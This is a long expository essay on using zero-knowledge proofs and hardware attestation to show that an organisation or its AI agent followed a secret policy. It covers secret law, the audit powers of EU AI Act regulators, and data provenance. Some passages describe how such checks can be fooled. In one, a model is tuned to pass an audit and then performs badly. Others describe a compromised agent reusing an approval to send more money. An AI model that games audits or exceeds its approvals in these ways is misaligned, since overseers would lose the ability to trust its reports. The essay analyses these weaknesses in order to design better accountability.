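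The core of OpenVM was sound, and the bug affected only programs that used the library. If such a program checked a screening company's signature on a risk rating, a cheating prover could get a valid proof for a rating that nobody had signed. An AI auditing tool found the bug, people at the security firm confirmed it, and OpenVM fixed it in version 1.6.0.

A bug in the checking program can ruin an attestation in much the same way. But an attacker who breaks an enclave may be able to read the secret policy as well as fake the verdict, whereas the OpenVM bug allowed forgery without giving outsiders a way to read the prover's secrets.

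Many proof systems also rely on the discrete logarithm problem being hard on some elliptic curve, and in December 2026 that assumption became less certain. Anthropic and OpenAI stated that the weaknesses they had found are in the underlying mathematics, so fixing a program will not remove them. They did not mention elliptic curves, pairings or zero-knowledge proofs, and they are keeping their methods secret. The post-quantum standards they cleared are for encryption and signatures, so a proof system is not safe just because those standards are.

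Both companies now plan to replace the vulnerable cryptography in their own systems by mid-2027, several years ahead of their earlier schedule. The NSA and two other US agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to the affected cryptography.

Outsiders have tried to work out the details. Valsorda points out that the NSA told organisations to look for pairing-based cryptography in their systems, and he takes this as another hint that curves of about 256 bits are vulnerable. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, mentions a second-hand report from the security expert Bruce Schneier that P-256, one of the most common curves, is broken, but warns that such scraps of information may be wrong.

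In *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*, Abrams (2026) reports that the foundation, which supports the blockchain's development, warned that today's computers can attack a cryptographic system used by privacy applications such as Tornado Cash, although the blockchain itself and ordinary wallets are safe. Tornado Cash pays out money in return for a zero-knowledge proof of an earlier deposit, so anyone who could forge that proof could take other people's money. The foundation urged users to withdraw their funds. Halvorsen (2026), in *Buterin*, identifies the weak part of the system as the elliptic curve BN254.

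Both of the proof systems measured in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* use the elliptic curve BN254. The paper had accepted the risk that a large quantum computer could break the curve, because an auditor needs the evidence for only five to ten years and such a computer is probably further away. An attack with ordinary computers defeats that reasoning and undermines the advice to store proofs and check them later. Once forgery is possible, an auditor can't tell an old honest proof from a new fake unless other evidence, such as a public log entry, shows when the prover made it.

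The paper's framework can instead use proof systems that depend only on hash functions, not elliptic curves. Their proofs are larger and take longer to check, and the paper does not measure them. Jolt Atlas also uses pairings, and Benno and colleagues list a post-quantum replacement as future work. The proving times above are therefore for cryptography that users may soon have to replace.

Attested hardware is also vulnerable, because an attestation can be trusted only if its signature can't be forged. Hurst explains that if an attacker can forge certificates under an old root key, everyone who still trusts that key is exposed. The attacker could then attest to any program without running an enclave. Signatures have a standard post-quantum replacement, ML-DSA, but some equipment may be unable to adopt it. Hurst advises buyers to ask vendors how they would change the algorithm a device uses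 to verify its firmware, because the change may require replacing the circuit board.

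## The case that an inspector must be able to read the policy

A proof of compliance doesn't reveal what the policy says, even if better cryptography stops the organisation from forging it. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (Goldwasser and Park, 2017) begins with a passage from Kafka in which nobles keep the laws secret from the people. The narrator is sure that the nobles apply the laws scrupulously, but he still finds it painful to live under laws he does not know. A zero-knowledge proof could confirm what he already believes about the nobles, but it would not show him the text of the laws.

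Goldwasser and Park propose a cryptographic compromise in which a government agency keeps records that it cannot backdate, and the public can check that the records obey the agency's rules without seeing either. This would reassure people who suspect the agency of breaking its own rules. But people who want to know whether the rules are any good want someone outside the agency to read them. Some would accept a regulator or an auditor, while others think everyone subject to a rule should be able to read it.

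### The argument against secret law

In *Secret Law*, Manes (2018) argues for public rules. He counts as law any general rule that officials treat as binding, including an internal manual, and considers it secret if the general public can't see it, even if Congress and the courts can. A driver stopped by police can find out her rights and contest an unlawful demand, but someone subject to a secret rule can't tell what it requires or whether an official has broken it.

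His main example is the US system of terrorist watch lists, which reportedly labelled about 680,000 people as known or suspected terrorists. The government kept the rules secret until journalists published a leaked copy in July 2014. Until then it had said only that officials needed "reasonable suspicion" to add a name, without saying what they had to suspect the person of. In one case an FBI agent misunderstood a form and put a Stanford graduate student on the No-Fly List. The government fought for years to keep her on the list and prevent a court from reviewing the decision.

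A compliance proof would have shown that the secret rule, applied to the agent's form, put her on the list, but it would not have exposed that mistake. To find it, someone had to compare the form with what the agent knew about her, and she could not ask for that comparison without knowing the contents of the form and the rule.

US judges have expressed the same dislike of secret rules. The federal appeals court in Washington wrote of a democratic country's "antipathy" to secret law, in a passage quoted in The Contrarian's *Sunshine Week*. But Manes finds that in practice the courts have let the executive keep a great deal of law secret.

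Manes would allow some secret rules, judging each by how much it affects the public, how unexpected it is, how much detail the government discloses, how long the secrecy lasts, and how widely officials share the rule. These tests help show how far his argument applies to private organisations. A firm's policy isn't law, and a supplier that dislikes the purchasing firm's secret limit loses little more than some time or a customer. But if every large bank used the same secret rule to refuse accounts, the position of the people refused would be much closer to that of someone on a watch list.

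The test about detail also suggests a compromise for the purchasing firm. It could announce that payments above a certain limit need a person's approval, and explain how to request it, while keeping the limit secret.

### A harsh rule or a mistake

As Fatonie and colleagues concede, an agent refused under a secret policy can't tell a harsh rule from a mistake. Suppose whoever typed in version 2 left out a zero and set the limit at $6,000. The policy engine refuses to pay a supplier's invoice for $20,000, and it can prove that the refusal is correct under the registered policy. It could also produce a valid proof if the record left out someone's approval of the payment, or if the policy interpreter misread the rule. From outside, all these refusals look like the result of a strict policy. An inspector who read the policy would probably notice the missing zero at once.

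Bamberger and colleagues, who favour wider use of proofs, acknowledge several such drawbacks. An auditor who sees less finds it harder to spot and correct mistakes. People also make chance discoveries when they read more than they asked for, and a proof of one narrow fact prevents this. Organisations might also become more secretive, because a firm that now releases a whole document because redacting it is too much work could release an easily produced proof instead.

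They give the example of a lender that uses proofs to avoid collecting data on race. Investigators would need that data to find out whether the lender's decisions disadvantage one group.

The strongest reason to insist on an inspector seems to be that a proof addresses a question chosen in advance, and an investigator may not know the right question before reading the file. This reason is stronger for some policies than for others. An inspector can read a spending policy in an afternoon, but even experts can fail to understand source code, as Kroll and colleagues observed. If a language model applies the policy, an inspector would learn more by testing the model than by reading its parameters.

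### The dispute over age checks

Sometimes people know the rule and object to it. Barnett (2026), writing for the EFF in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs Aren’t Age Verification Silver Bullets*, criticises laws that make websites check users' ages. Supporters say people can prove they are over 18 without revealing anything else. Barnett replies that such proofs "push the burden of trust down the road" to whoever issues the proof of age. The issuer could track each use, or a government could press it to cut off someone's access.

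She also reports that the zero-knowledge features of the European Union's age-check app worked only in a closed demonstration version, and that a security researcher used a browser extension to make the app accept the same "over-18" token repeatedly.

The Age Verification Providers Association, a trade body, answers that she is blaming the technology for bad deployments. It says a well-designed system doesn't need a single issuer and can prevent issuers from learning where people present their proofs. The association is right about tracking. The browser trick is also weak evidence against zero-knowledge proofs if the researcher used it on the released app, where those proofs were switched off.

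An issuer that can't see where people use their credentials can still refuse to issue one. Anyone it refuses by mistake needs a reason and a way to appeal, and a better proof system provides neither. The EFF opposes mandatory age checks altogether, so it isn't asking for an inspector. Its objection still applies to proofs about secret policies, because proving that someone followed a rule doesn't show that the rule is right.

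### What authorities can already demand

Regulators have to judge rules as well as check that people follow them, and some already have the power to read them. The European Union's AI Act gives this power to market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce it. According to the European Commission's *Market surveillance and control of AI systems in the Union market*, these authorities can work remotely and can obtain documentation and, under certain conditions, source code.

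The Act gives authorities broad powers over documents. Article 74, in the text published by activeMind.legal, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to give authorities "full access" to the documentation and to the data used to train, validate and test the systems. But authorities may ask only for what is relevant and necessary to their task. The Act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, so an authority can compare the documents with what the system did.

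Source code has more protection. The law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces the two conditions, both of which must hold when an authority makes a reasoned request:

- The authority needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk AI.
- The authority has exhausted the tests and checks that it can base on the provider's data and documentation, or those checks have proved insufficient.

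Compliance proofs might matter under the second condition. If an authority accepted them as part of its checks, a provider could argue that the authority didn't need the source code yet. That would postpone a request for the code, but it wouldn't limit the authority's access to the documentation. The Act lets officials read the material they obtain and protects trade secrets by requiring them to keep it confidential.

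These powers cover only high-risk systems, so an authority probably could not use them to read the purchasing firm's $60,000 limit. A 2026 amending regulation may also have narrowed them. According to one of its recitals, the original definition of a "safety component" risked classing too many systems as high-risk. The Act's duties take effect in stages, so a provider has to check the amended timetable for its kind of system.

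Pehlivan, Forg and Valcke (2024) explain in *The EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act* that when a regulated financial institution uses a high-risk system in direct connection with its financial services, its ordinary financial supervisor normally enforces the Act. A bank that uses AI to score borrowers would therefore have to open its documentation to that supervisor. The supervisor can then compare the scoring rules with the bank's losses and complaints, which it couldn't do if it had only a proof that the bank followed unseen rules.

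### Surveillance orders that become public later

In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018) look for a compromise where the general rules are public. US law lets investigators obtain people's data from technology companies, usually with a court order. Judges often seal these orders so that suspects don't find out. In 2016 Google received 27,850 requests from US law enforcement, covering 57,392 accounts.

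Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, has described what happens when nobody can contest such orders. The target can't appeal because she doesn't know about the order. Companies save money by cooperating. When a judge refuses an agency's request, the agency often doesn't appeal either, because it fears a precedent that would make surveillance harder. As a result, judges get "literally no appellate guidance". Contesting a decision also helps people in later cases, because it lets higher courts correct the rule. Smith also found that many temporary seals became permanent because the courts forgot about them.

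Frankle and colleagues propose a public log to which entries can be added but not changed. MIT News calls the system AUDIT. It works in four steps:

1. The judge posts a commitment to the sealed order and the date on which the seal expires.
2. The agency posts a commitment to its request for data, with a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches the order.
3. The company posts a commitment to the data it hands over, with a proof that it supplied only what the order covers.
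4. When the seal expires, the public can ask the court to open the order and can check the text against the commitment. If the court refuses, everyone can see that it has refused.

The proofs would catch some abuses while the order is still secret. In 2016, police arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor who had forged judges' signatures for about a year to spy on a love interest. Under this system, the prosecutor could not have shown that the surveillance requests matched a judge's commitment.

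The courts could also publish statistics without revealing any one judge's cases. Each judge would split her figures into 12 coded shares and send one to each regional court of appeals. Any 11 of the shares would reveal nothing, but the 12 courts could jointly compute a national total. Congress could then argue about how much surveillance the law allows without seeing the individual orders.

An agency and a company could together evade the system by posting nothing or by posting matching false entries. Frankle and colleagues rely on the trial judge to catch this by checking the log when the agency uses the data as evidence. That check wouldn't help people whom the agency never prosecutes.

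This design uses proofs while secrecy is necessary and disclosure afterwards. The purchasing firm could do the same by publishing each version of its policy some years after replacing it, when the old limits no longer give suppliers an advantage.

### Whether courts and regulators accept proofs

Several groups have designed proofs for courts and regulators. Bitan and colleagues based their proof of concept on real criminal cases in which police collected evidence with a modified file-sharing program. Their design would let a defence expert challenge the program and check the police's answers.

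*ZKAP*, by the lawyer Radoslavov, proposes turning duties under the AI Act into equations, so that a company could prove it had met them without showing its model. He published the idea on a European Commission discussion site, which does not amount to official support, and he says no working prototype exists. He leaves concepts such as reasonableness and proportionality to human judgement, but disputes between regulators and companies are often about those concepts.

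No court or regulator in these examples accepted a zero-knowledge proof in place of disclosure. BIS and ERC-8262 also treat official approval as still to come. EU law on identity wallets encourages such proofs, but only to keep personal facts private, not rules. A firm with a secret policy should therefore expect an investigator with the power to demand the text to do so.

### Opening the commitment to an auditor

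A firm can keep its policy from the public and still let an inspector read it. For example, an auditor might ask about the $70,000 payment that the guard approved at 11:30 under version 1.

1. The firm opens the commitment to version 1 for her, and she confirms that this commitment is under the policy root in the payment's verdict.
2. She reads the policy and decides whether an $80,000 limit satisfies the legal rule and whether the other rules make sense.
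3. She applies the policy to the payment herself, which may reveal a fault in the interpreter.

The firm can't pass off a stricter policy as version 1. The inspector can check an old payment this way only if the registry has kept the old commitments.

Fatonie and colleagues designed ERC-8354 with this kind of audit in mind. They forbid firms to blind the commitment by mixing in a separate secret key. A firm could hand over that key along with the text, so their claim that blinding would make the commitment impossible to check, even for someone who has the policy, is too strong. The advantage of an unblinded commitment is that the auditor doesn't need the firm's help. If an employee leaks the policy file or the police seize it, anyone who has the complete file can confirm that it is the registered policy. With a blinded commitment, the firm could claim to have lost the key. The drawback of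 an unblinded commitment is that a competitor who gets a leaked copy can also confirm that it is genuine.

Fatonie and colleagues also encourage each organisation to publish a disclosure policy that sets out who can compel it to show its rules, on what grounds and how quickly. The purchasing firm might promise to show its rules to its insurer's auditor within ten working days of any payment dispute. Fatonie and colleagues advise others to treat an organisation that won't show anyone its rules as "an unaccountable oracle with extra steps".

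This is good advice, but the standard cannot enforce it. If the firm misses its own deadline, its proofs remain valid and the guard keeps accepting them. Outsiders would learn of the broken promise only if the auditor told them.

Opening the commitment to an auditor largely meets the concerns of a regulator, who mainly needs to read the policy and be sure it is the right one. Manes would still call the rules secret, because the people they affect can't read them, but he would probably prefer disclosure to an auditor over complete secrecy, since he finds a rule less troubling when more people have access to it.

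### What a counterparty can ask for

The supplier can't compel the firm to open its policy, but it can ask for a contractual right to inspect it. For instance, the contract could let a named auditor read the policy if the two sides dispute a payment. A large supplier may get such a clause, but a small one that depends on the firm's orders will probably have to accept the firm's existing disclosure policy.

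Bamberger and colleagues describe a way for a regulator to vouch for a program that must stay secret. The regulator reads the program, attaches a letter saying that it passed, and signs the two together. Whoever runs the program later gives a zero-knowledge proof that a program with a valid signature produced the result. For the purchasing firm, the proof would show that it knows a policy P and a signature S such that

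Verify(K, P, S) = valid and P(a) = allow.

K is the inspector's public key, which anyone can use to check their signatures. The action a is also public, while P and S stay secret. The supplier learns that an inspector read and approved the policy that allowed this payment. It has to trust the inspector's judgement, but it no longer has to take the firm's word that the policy is sound.

The inspector must decide how much the signature covers. The regulator that approved New York's DNA program, the Forensic Statistical Tool, failed to specify whether a bug fix or a move to another operating system would require a new approval. That apparently left unnamed employees of the medical examiner's office to decide which changes mattered.

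If the inspector signs the exact text of version 1, the firm needs another signature before it can lower the limit from $80,000 to $60,000. That would be a burden for a firm that changes its rules every week. The inspector could instead approve the rules with any limit up to $100,000. The firm could then make the change without asking, but it could also enter $6,000 by mistake, and the inspector's signature would still be valid.

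This arrangement is less useful to a supplier whose invoice the firm refuses. The inspector's signature shows that the policy was acceptable in general, but it doesn't explain why the invoice failed. To find out, the supplier needs someone at the firm who can see both the policy and the payment record, and who has the authority to correct a mistake.

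## Whether a proof can show that a hidden policy is good enough

A firm that commits to the policy "always allow" can always produce a valid proof, because every payment obeys that policy. Fatonie and colleagues acknowledge this and forbid developers who adopt ERC-8354 from treating a verdict as evidence that the policy behind it is safe. They call a policy's merit a separate question, "answered socially rather than cryptographically".

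An outsider who wants to know that a payment was lawful has to be sure of three things:

- The interpreter applied the committed policy to this payment.
- The interpreter applies policies the way their authors intended.
- The policy satisfies the legal rule.

An ERC-8354 verdict proves that the interpreter ran on the committed policy and returned "allow". It does not show whether the interpreter is accurate or the policy is any good.

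### A consistently wrong interpreter

Suppose the purchasing firm records payments in dollars, but the interpreter's programmer thought the amounts were in cents and had the program divide each one by 100. The interpreter reads a $500,000 payment as $5,000 and allows it because that is within version 1's $80,000 limit. It makes the same mistake every time, and every proof is valid. An inspector who read version 1 would find nothing wrong. Fatonie and colleagues describe such an interpreter as "faithful to itself" and explain that a verifier can't tell it from a correct one.

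The proposed signed public record for each interpreter would let others trace a false entry to whoever signed it, but it couldn't prevent false entries.

The interpreter doesn't have to be secret, so outsiders can also test it on invented policies and payments. One test with a large amount would expose the error about cents, but an error that appears only under an unusual combination of rules would be harder to find. The content of the policy is even harder to judge, because the firm wants to hide it.

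### Comparing the whole policy with a public rule

The firm can answer the "always allow" objection by proving something about its whole policy. Let R be the legal rule, in a form that a machine can apply. The firm proves that R permits every action that its policy P allows. In other words, no action a satisfies

P(a) = allow and R(a) = forbid.

"Always allow" fails this test under any rule that forbids anything.

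Version 1 satisfies the $100,000 rule because it allows no payment above $80,000 without sign-off. A policy with a $120,000 limit fails because it would allow a payment of $110,000 without sign-off. The firm could still prove that each payment obeyed that policy, but not that the policy stays within the rule.

The firm needs only one such proof for each version of its policy, so it could wait hours for the proof to be produced. If every payment must also have a valid verdict, the regulator knows that the firm's agent can't make a payment that breaks the rule, as long as the interpreter works correctly and the facts are true.

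The supplier gains much less, because it already knows that its invoice is for $70,000 and can apply the public rule itself. Even if the amount were secret, the firm could prove that this one payment satisfies the rule, which is easier than proving something about the whole policy. A proof about the whole policy is useful mainly to a regulator or insurer, who cares about payments that nobody has proposed yet.

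The test also doesn't detect policies that are too strict. "Always deny" passes it, and so would the version in which someone mistyped the limit as $6,000. To catch such policies, the two sides would need a second public rule listing payments the firm must allow, and a proof that the policy allows them all.

### A single secret limit

A policy that is just one limit L is good enough if L is at most $100,000. The firm can commit to L and prove this with the kind of range proof that Gopalakrishna uses for hidden amounts, which takes milliseconds.

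The firm would have to publish the form of its policy, "signed off or at most L", and the interpreter would have to reject policies in any other form. Otherwise the hidden text could contain another line, such as one that exempts a favoured supplier from the limit. For a simple spending policy, publishing the form and hiding the limit seems most practical.

### What a longer policy needs

A policy with many interacting rules needs the full comparison, and someone has to write the legal rule formally. The regulator should do this, because a firm could choose a lenient version.

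Terms such as "amount" must also have the same meaning in the policy and the rule. Suppose the firm's limit is $95,000 before tax, the legal rule applies to the amount including tax, and the tax is 10%. A payment at the firm's limit comes to $104,500 with tax and breaks the rule, but a solver that treats the two amounts as one quantity finds no conflict. AWS's *Prove it part 2*, which explains how to turn written policies into logic, gives every variable a name, a type and a description. It calls the descriptions "the single most important factor in accuracy".

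Finally, the firm has to prove in zero knowledge that no violation exists, and the verifier has to be sure that the firm didn't slip a contradiction into the hidden policy. Shen and colleagues use three checks:

- The public part states the rule correctly and doesn't contradict itself.
- The secret part doesn't contradict itself.
- The two parts have only the agreed variables in common, such as the amount and the sign-off.

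The last check is needed because the public part may contain a variable that means "this payment breaks the rule". If a firm could use that variable in its secret part, it could declare the variable false. Each part would still be consistent on its own, but together they would mean that no payment could count as a violation.

For a payment policy, these checks would not be enough. Suppose the registered policy is "always allow", but the secret formula says that no payment is above $80,000. The formula is consistent and uses only agreed variables, so it passes, and the firm gets a valid proof about a policy it doesn't have. The firm must also prove that the formula faithfully translates the registered policy. *Privacy-preserving SAT Solving* describes research on verifying secret programs in which the owner first proves that the program translates into the formula, without revealing either,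 and then proves that the formula meets the specification.

The time a proof takes depends heavily on what the policy calculates. Shen and colleagues tested their method on secret chip designs. A circuit that compares two 10-bit numbers, which go up to 1,023, took 14 seconds. Multiplication took 53 seconds for 4-bit numbers, about seven minutes for 5-bit numbers and 69 minutes for 6-bit numbers. A faster variant cuts these times by more than half but reveals more about the structure of the argument. The method could therefore be impractical for a policy that multiplies prices by quantities. The arithmetic rules that Luick and colleagues use suit limits in dollars but allow multiplication only by fixed numbers.

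### What the proof reveals

Shen and colleagues' method reveals the size of the secret circuit. If the secret were a policy, its size would give a rough idea of how many rules it contains.

The claim being proved can also reveal part of the hidden policy. Proving that version 1 stays within the $100,000 rule shows everyone that its limit is at most $100,000. If the firm agreed to repeat the proof for any rule an outsider proposed, the outsider could try $90,000, then $80,000, then $79,999, and find the exact limit. The firm should therefore agree on one rule with its regulator and refuse other requests.

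Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking*, give a similar warning about their method, which proves that a secret system always follows a public specification. If the specification is detailed enough to determine the system, anyone can reconstruct the system from it. They also point out that a missing proof is not evidence of a violation, because the owner of a compliant system may be unable to find a proof.

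Their method is relevant because some legal rules, such as a ban on splitting payments, concern sequences of actions. One of their examples is a device that sends a connection request and waits for a reply. It makes at most three attempts, and the maximum wait increases each time. To show that the device never waits for ever, the prover publishes a countdown, which assigns a number to every possible state of the device. The number never goes up, and it goes down with every step spent waiting, so the waiting must end. The verifier sees the countdown but not the device's program, and the zero-knowledge proof shows that the program always follows these rules.

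Within two hours, the prototype could handle systems of any structure with up to about 4,000 states, or about two million states if simple linear arithmetic described the system. A running total in whole dollars, up to $2 million, has about that many values.

### Has anyone done this for real policies?

People have compared real policies with public rules for years, without keeping anything private. *Formal Checking of Multiple Firewalls* (2012) used an SMT solver to check whether the combined rules of several firewalls conform to an organisation's security policy. Its case study was a corporate network with three zones and three firewalls.

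*IVeri* (2022) comes closest to doing the same with secret rules. Internet operators make agreements about how they will exchange traffic, but each keeps its router settings private. *IVeri* checks whether the settings carry out the agreement, using a solver that reveals neither side's sensitive information. The paper reports that a prototype had reasonable overhead in tests. The settings are real operating rules, and the agreement is much like a contract between a firm and its supplier. However, the two operators run the check together, and neither gets a proof it can show to others.

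No published system seems to compare a company's secret policy for payments or AI agents with a legal rule. The parts needed to build one exist separately, and the proof that a hidden formula matches a registered policy is probably the hardest to add.

### Proofs about hidden models

Researchers have made more progress with policies that take the form of a machine-learning model. A bank's lending policy, for example, may be a neural network that approves or rejects applicants. The public rule might limit the difference in approval rates between two groups:

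gap = |approval rate of group A − approval rate of group B|.

Running the hidden model on a set of test cases and proving each result is slow, and the proof covers only those cases. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates an upper bound on the gap from the model's parameters and a few statistics about applicants. These statistics, which could come from a census, include the difference between the two groups' averages on each measure, such as income. The bound holds for any set of applicants that fits the statistics.

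FairZK proved the bound for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. Zhang and colleagues estimate that an earlier method, which proves the model's answers on test cases, would take about four days (343,000 seconds) for a model with 62,000 parameters.

A lender that approves everyone has a gap of zero, so an "always allow" policy passes this test. Zhang and colleagues mention such trivial models. A regulator would need to test for accuracy as well as fairness.

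Accuracy is harder to prove without test data, but a company that knows the test cases in advance can prepare a model that passes the audit and performs badly afterwards. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*. One of their models was over 99% accurate on the audit data and under 30% accurate on new data of the same kind. The proofs were valid, but they covered only the audit data. Six of the nine published methods they examined were at least partly vulnerable.

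Luck and colleagues recommend using test data independent of the model and its training data, and warn against using public datasets or reusing a test after the company has learned much of it. A formal comparison with a legal rule avoids this problem because it covers every possible action, but nobody can write such a comparison for a requirement like "gives accurate answers".

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of independent tests to large language models. The company fixes its model before the auditor chooses the test texts, and a zero-knowledge proof shows how the model scored on them. In tests of the individual operations that the method covers, proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof took less than half a second. Zhang and colleagues had described 15 minutes for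 one answer from a 13-billion-parameter model as the most advanced result in 2025. Two minutes is still too long for most payments but fine for an audit.

Other systems prove facts about how a company made its model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes two:

- With ZkAudit, a company commits to its training data and its model and proves that the model came from that data. Auditors can then ask for the result of any calculation on them. According to *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, the uses include checks for censorship and copyright violations.
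- Confidential-PROFITT proves that a company trained a decision tree, a model made of yes-or-no questions, under fairness constraints.

*ZKPROV* (2025) proves that a language model's training data came from approved sources, without revealing the data or the model.

Such proofs can show that a company met a formal requirement without showing that it achieved the requirement's purpose. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Policharla, 2024) gives the example of US health insurance. The Affordable Care Act lets insurers set premiums using only location, age, tobacco use, plan type and whether the plan covers dependents. An insurer could prove that its training data contained nothing else, but the model could still treat groups differently because age and location can help predict a person's race or gender. Policharla concludes that someone must audit the whole training process.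 He and his colleagues developed proofs for this, but proving the training of a simple statistical model on four gigabytes of data took about 4,000 times as much work as the training.

### Standards with no formula

Many legal duties use words such as "reasonable" or "appropriate". If the law required the purchasing firm to have "appropriate controls" on its payments, there would be no formal rule R to compare the firm's policy with. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* notes that any audit needs a baseline set in advance.

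A regulator could turn part of such a duty into a number, for example by announcing that requiring sign-off above $100,000 counts as appropriate. The firm could then prove that its policy meets that standard, but the regulator would have made the difficult judgement about what is appropriate without seeing the policy. A $100,000 threshold may be sensible for a firm that buys machinery but far too high for one whose invoices are usually about $2,000.

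### Certifying a committed policy

When no formula can determine whether a policy is good enough, an auditor can judge the policy and certify the commitment to it. Luck and colleagues describe this for an insurance company that uses a secret model to decide claims. Once the model passes the audit, the auditor may sign the company's commitment to it, and a proof with each later decision shows customers that the company hasn't switched models.

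The purchasing firm's certificate should identify both the policy and the interpreter, and state which standard the auditor applied. Outsiders would then need to check that each verdict comes from the certified policy and interpreter. ERC-8354 makes it harder to check the policy, because its verdicts show a hash of the whole registry rather than the commitment to the policy in use. The firm could instead prove that the auditor signed the policy behind each verdict, as Bamberger and colleagues propose for secret programs.

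Vendors can already get secret products certified. The US government may use only cryptographic software and devices certified under a standard called FIPS 140-2. Auditors inspect the software and run tests before a vendor gets a certificate. Luick and colleagues want vendors to be able to prove compliance without showing their code, which could work for requirements that have a formal definition.

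A certificate is only as reliable as the certifier. Policharla points out that auditors are typically businesses paid by the companies they audit, which gives them a reason to be lenient. A regulator or an insurer could choose the auditor instead.

Certifiers also make honest mistakes. In a discussion of *ERC-8274*, a proposed standard for checking AI outputs, developers tried combining an ERC-8354 proof with an independent signed review. They tested a blockchain call that did nothing. The proof showed that a secret policy, a list with one approved address, allowed the call. The reviewer rejected the call, partly because a bug had added every address mentioned in earlier rejections to its blocklist, including innocent ones. The signature on the review was valid, and outsiders learned of the mistake only because the reviewer's developer published the reasons for the rejection.

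## Whether the facts are true and every action was checked

Even an auditor-certified policy gives the wrong result if the record of a payment is false. Suppose the purchasing firm's agent pays a supplier $170,000 without sign-off. The firm commits to the number $70,000 and proves to its insurer that this number is under the $100,000 limit. The proof is valid, but the firm made the number up. The firm could also make no proof for this payment. The insurer would then receive valid proofs for the other payments and have no sign that one was missing.

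Under ERC-8354, the firm can't misstate the amount, because the paying contract computes the action's commitment from the payment it is about to make. But a blockchain contract can't directly access outside facts, such as whether a person signed off or how much a bank transferred.

### Getting facts from their source

The simplest remedy is a signature from whoever holds the original record. In one arrangement Gopalakrishna describes, the source gives the agent the value with a signature that covers the value and the random number used in its commitment. The agent sees the value but can't change it without invalidating the signature. If the bank signs the commitment itself, the insurer can check the signature without learning the amount. junbeomlee suggests a similar method for prices in ERC-8366, where a policy can require a quote signed with a merchant's registered key. Someone who stole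 that key could sign false prices and get around the price cap, but couldn't redirect the payment.

A sign-off also needs a trustworthy source. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes an invented firm that says a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders. One email went out after somebody confirmed it in the agent's chat window. The firm's policy required an approval from a separate authorisation server, but the server had none. The confirmation showed only that the chat program had logged a click under someone's account. For payments, a system outside the agent's control should record each sign-off with the supplier and the amount. Otherwise, the agent could use an approval for $105,000 to send more.

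Gopalakrishna prefers to run the proving program beside the source, which also signs the commitment. The agent never handles the amount, so an attacker who takes over the agent can't alter the amount. But the insurer has to trust the firm about where the program runs.

An enclave can give the insurer evidence of which program read the value. Amazon's Nitro Enclaves have no network connection, so all their traffic passes through a host machine that the firm controls. Gopalakrishna therefore requires an encrypted connection that runs from the bank's system into the enclave's memory. The measured code must include the details for recognising the real bank, or the host could connect the enclave to a fake one. Any password the bank requires must be available only to an enclave with the right measurement. The host could then delay or block the data but not read or change it. Gopalakrishna has specified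 this connection but not built it.

### Linking the attestation to the proof

If the firm sends an attestation and a proof side by side, it can swap either one. It could run the approved program on a genuine $70,000 payment and attach that attestation to a proof about an invented number. Gopalakrishna prevents this by linking the two in both directions:

1. The program commits to the value, which gives C.
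2. The enclave produces an attestation containing SHA-384(C, rule, version, nonce, action), where SHA-384 is a hash function and the nonce is the gateway's single-use number.
3. The program hashes the whole attestation into the calculation that produces the proof's challenges, and then makes the proof.

The attestation is valid only for this commitment and request, and the proof is valid only with this attestation.

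The proof and the attestation must use the same nonce, with the same expiry time. Gopalakrishna warns that with two separate nonces, an attacker could combine a fresh attestation with an old proof, or an old attestation with a fresh proof. The old attestation is the greater danger, because an old proof depends on a different attestation and should fail anyway. Suppose an enclave reads an order for $70,000 at 11:00, and someone raises the order to $170,000 at 11:20. With separate nonces, the firm might present the 11:00 attestation with a new proof at 11:30. With a shared nonce, the gateway would find the old nonce in the attestation and reject it.

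The governance team signs both the rules and the expected measurement of the proving program, so a compromised agent can't substitute a different program.

Gopalakrishna tested the design only with a mock attestation authority, whose signing key anyone could work out. The tests show that the software accepts matching pairs and rejects mismatched ones, but not whether the design is secure against someone who controls the machine. In an early version, the program always attested, but the gateway expected an attestation only when a rule required a particular measurement, so without such a rule every proof failed. Real hardware would require checking the vendor's certificates and would add several kilobytes of attestation to each proof. Any rebuild of the program would change its measurement, so the governance team would have to sign a new one.

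Even a working enclave shows only what the source's record contained. If the source is the firm's own accounting system, the firm can enter a false amount before the enclave reads it. The insurer should therefore prefer a reading from the bank.

### Proving where web data came from

Many banks won't sign data specially for their customers' proofs. Their websites use TLS, the standard protocol for secure web connections, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* points out that TLS does not digitally sign the data it carries. This makes a saved page from the bank's website weak evidence, because the firm could have edited it.

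There are three main ways to prove where such data came from without changing the website:

- An enclave fetches the page and attests to it.
- The firm and an independent notary make the connection together.
- The firm connects through a checker, which relays the encrypted traffic.

In the notary method described in *VET Your Agent* (2025), the firm and the notary must complete the connection together, but only the firm can read the data. The notary signs a commitment to the exchange, and the firm later shows the insurer selected parts. The firm and the notary could invent the whole exchange if they colluded, so the insurer should choose the notary.

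Systems of this kind are called "zkTLS", and *πCreds* (2026) reports that several are in production. The name is misleading for systems that rely on enclaves, since those use no zero-knowledge proofs. The notary method is awkward for agents that reach services through an intermediary. According to *TrustedARI* (2026), existing versions may expose the data to the intermediary or require slow proofs about the entire exchange.

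These methods can show that a bank page is genuine, but the firm still chooses which pages to show.

### Why the firm's own records can't show that nothing is missing

Zhao proves that an auditor can't establish from an organisation's own records alone that all its actions complied. Suppose a firm's log for March shows two payments, both with the required sign-off. The log would be identical if the firm had also made a third payment without sign-off and left it out, so an insurer who reads only the log can't tell whether that happened. Signatures don't help, because leaving out the third payment changes nothing that the firm signed. For the same reason, even a thousand valid compliance proofs can't show that every action complied.

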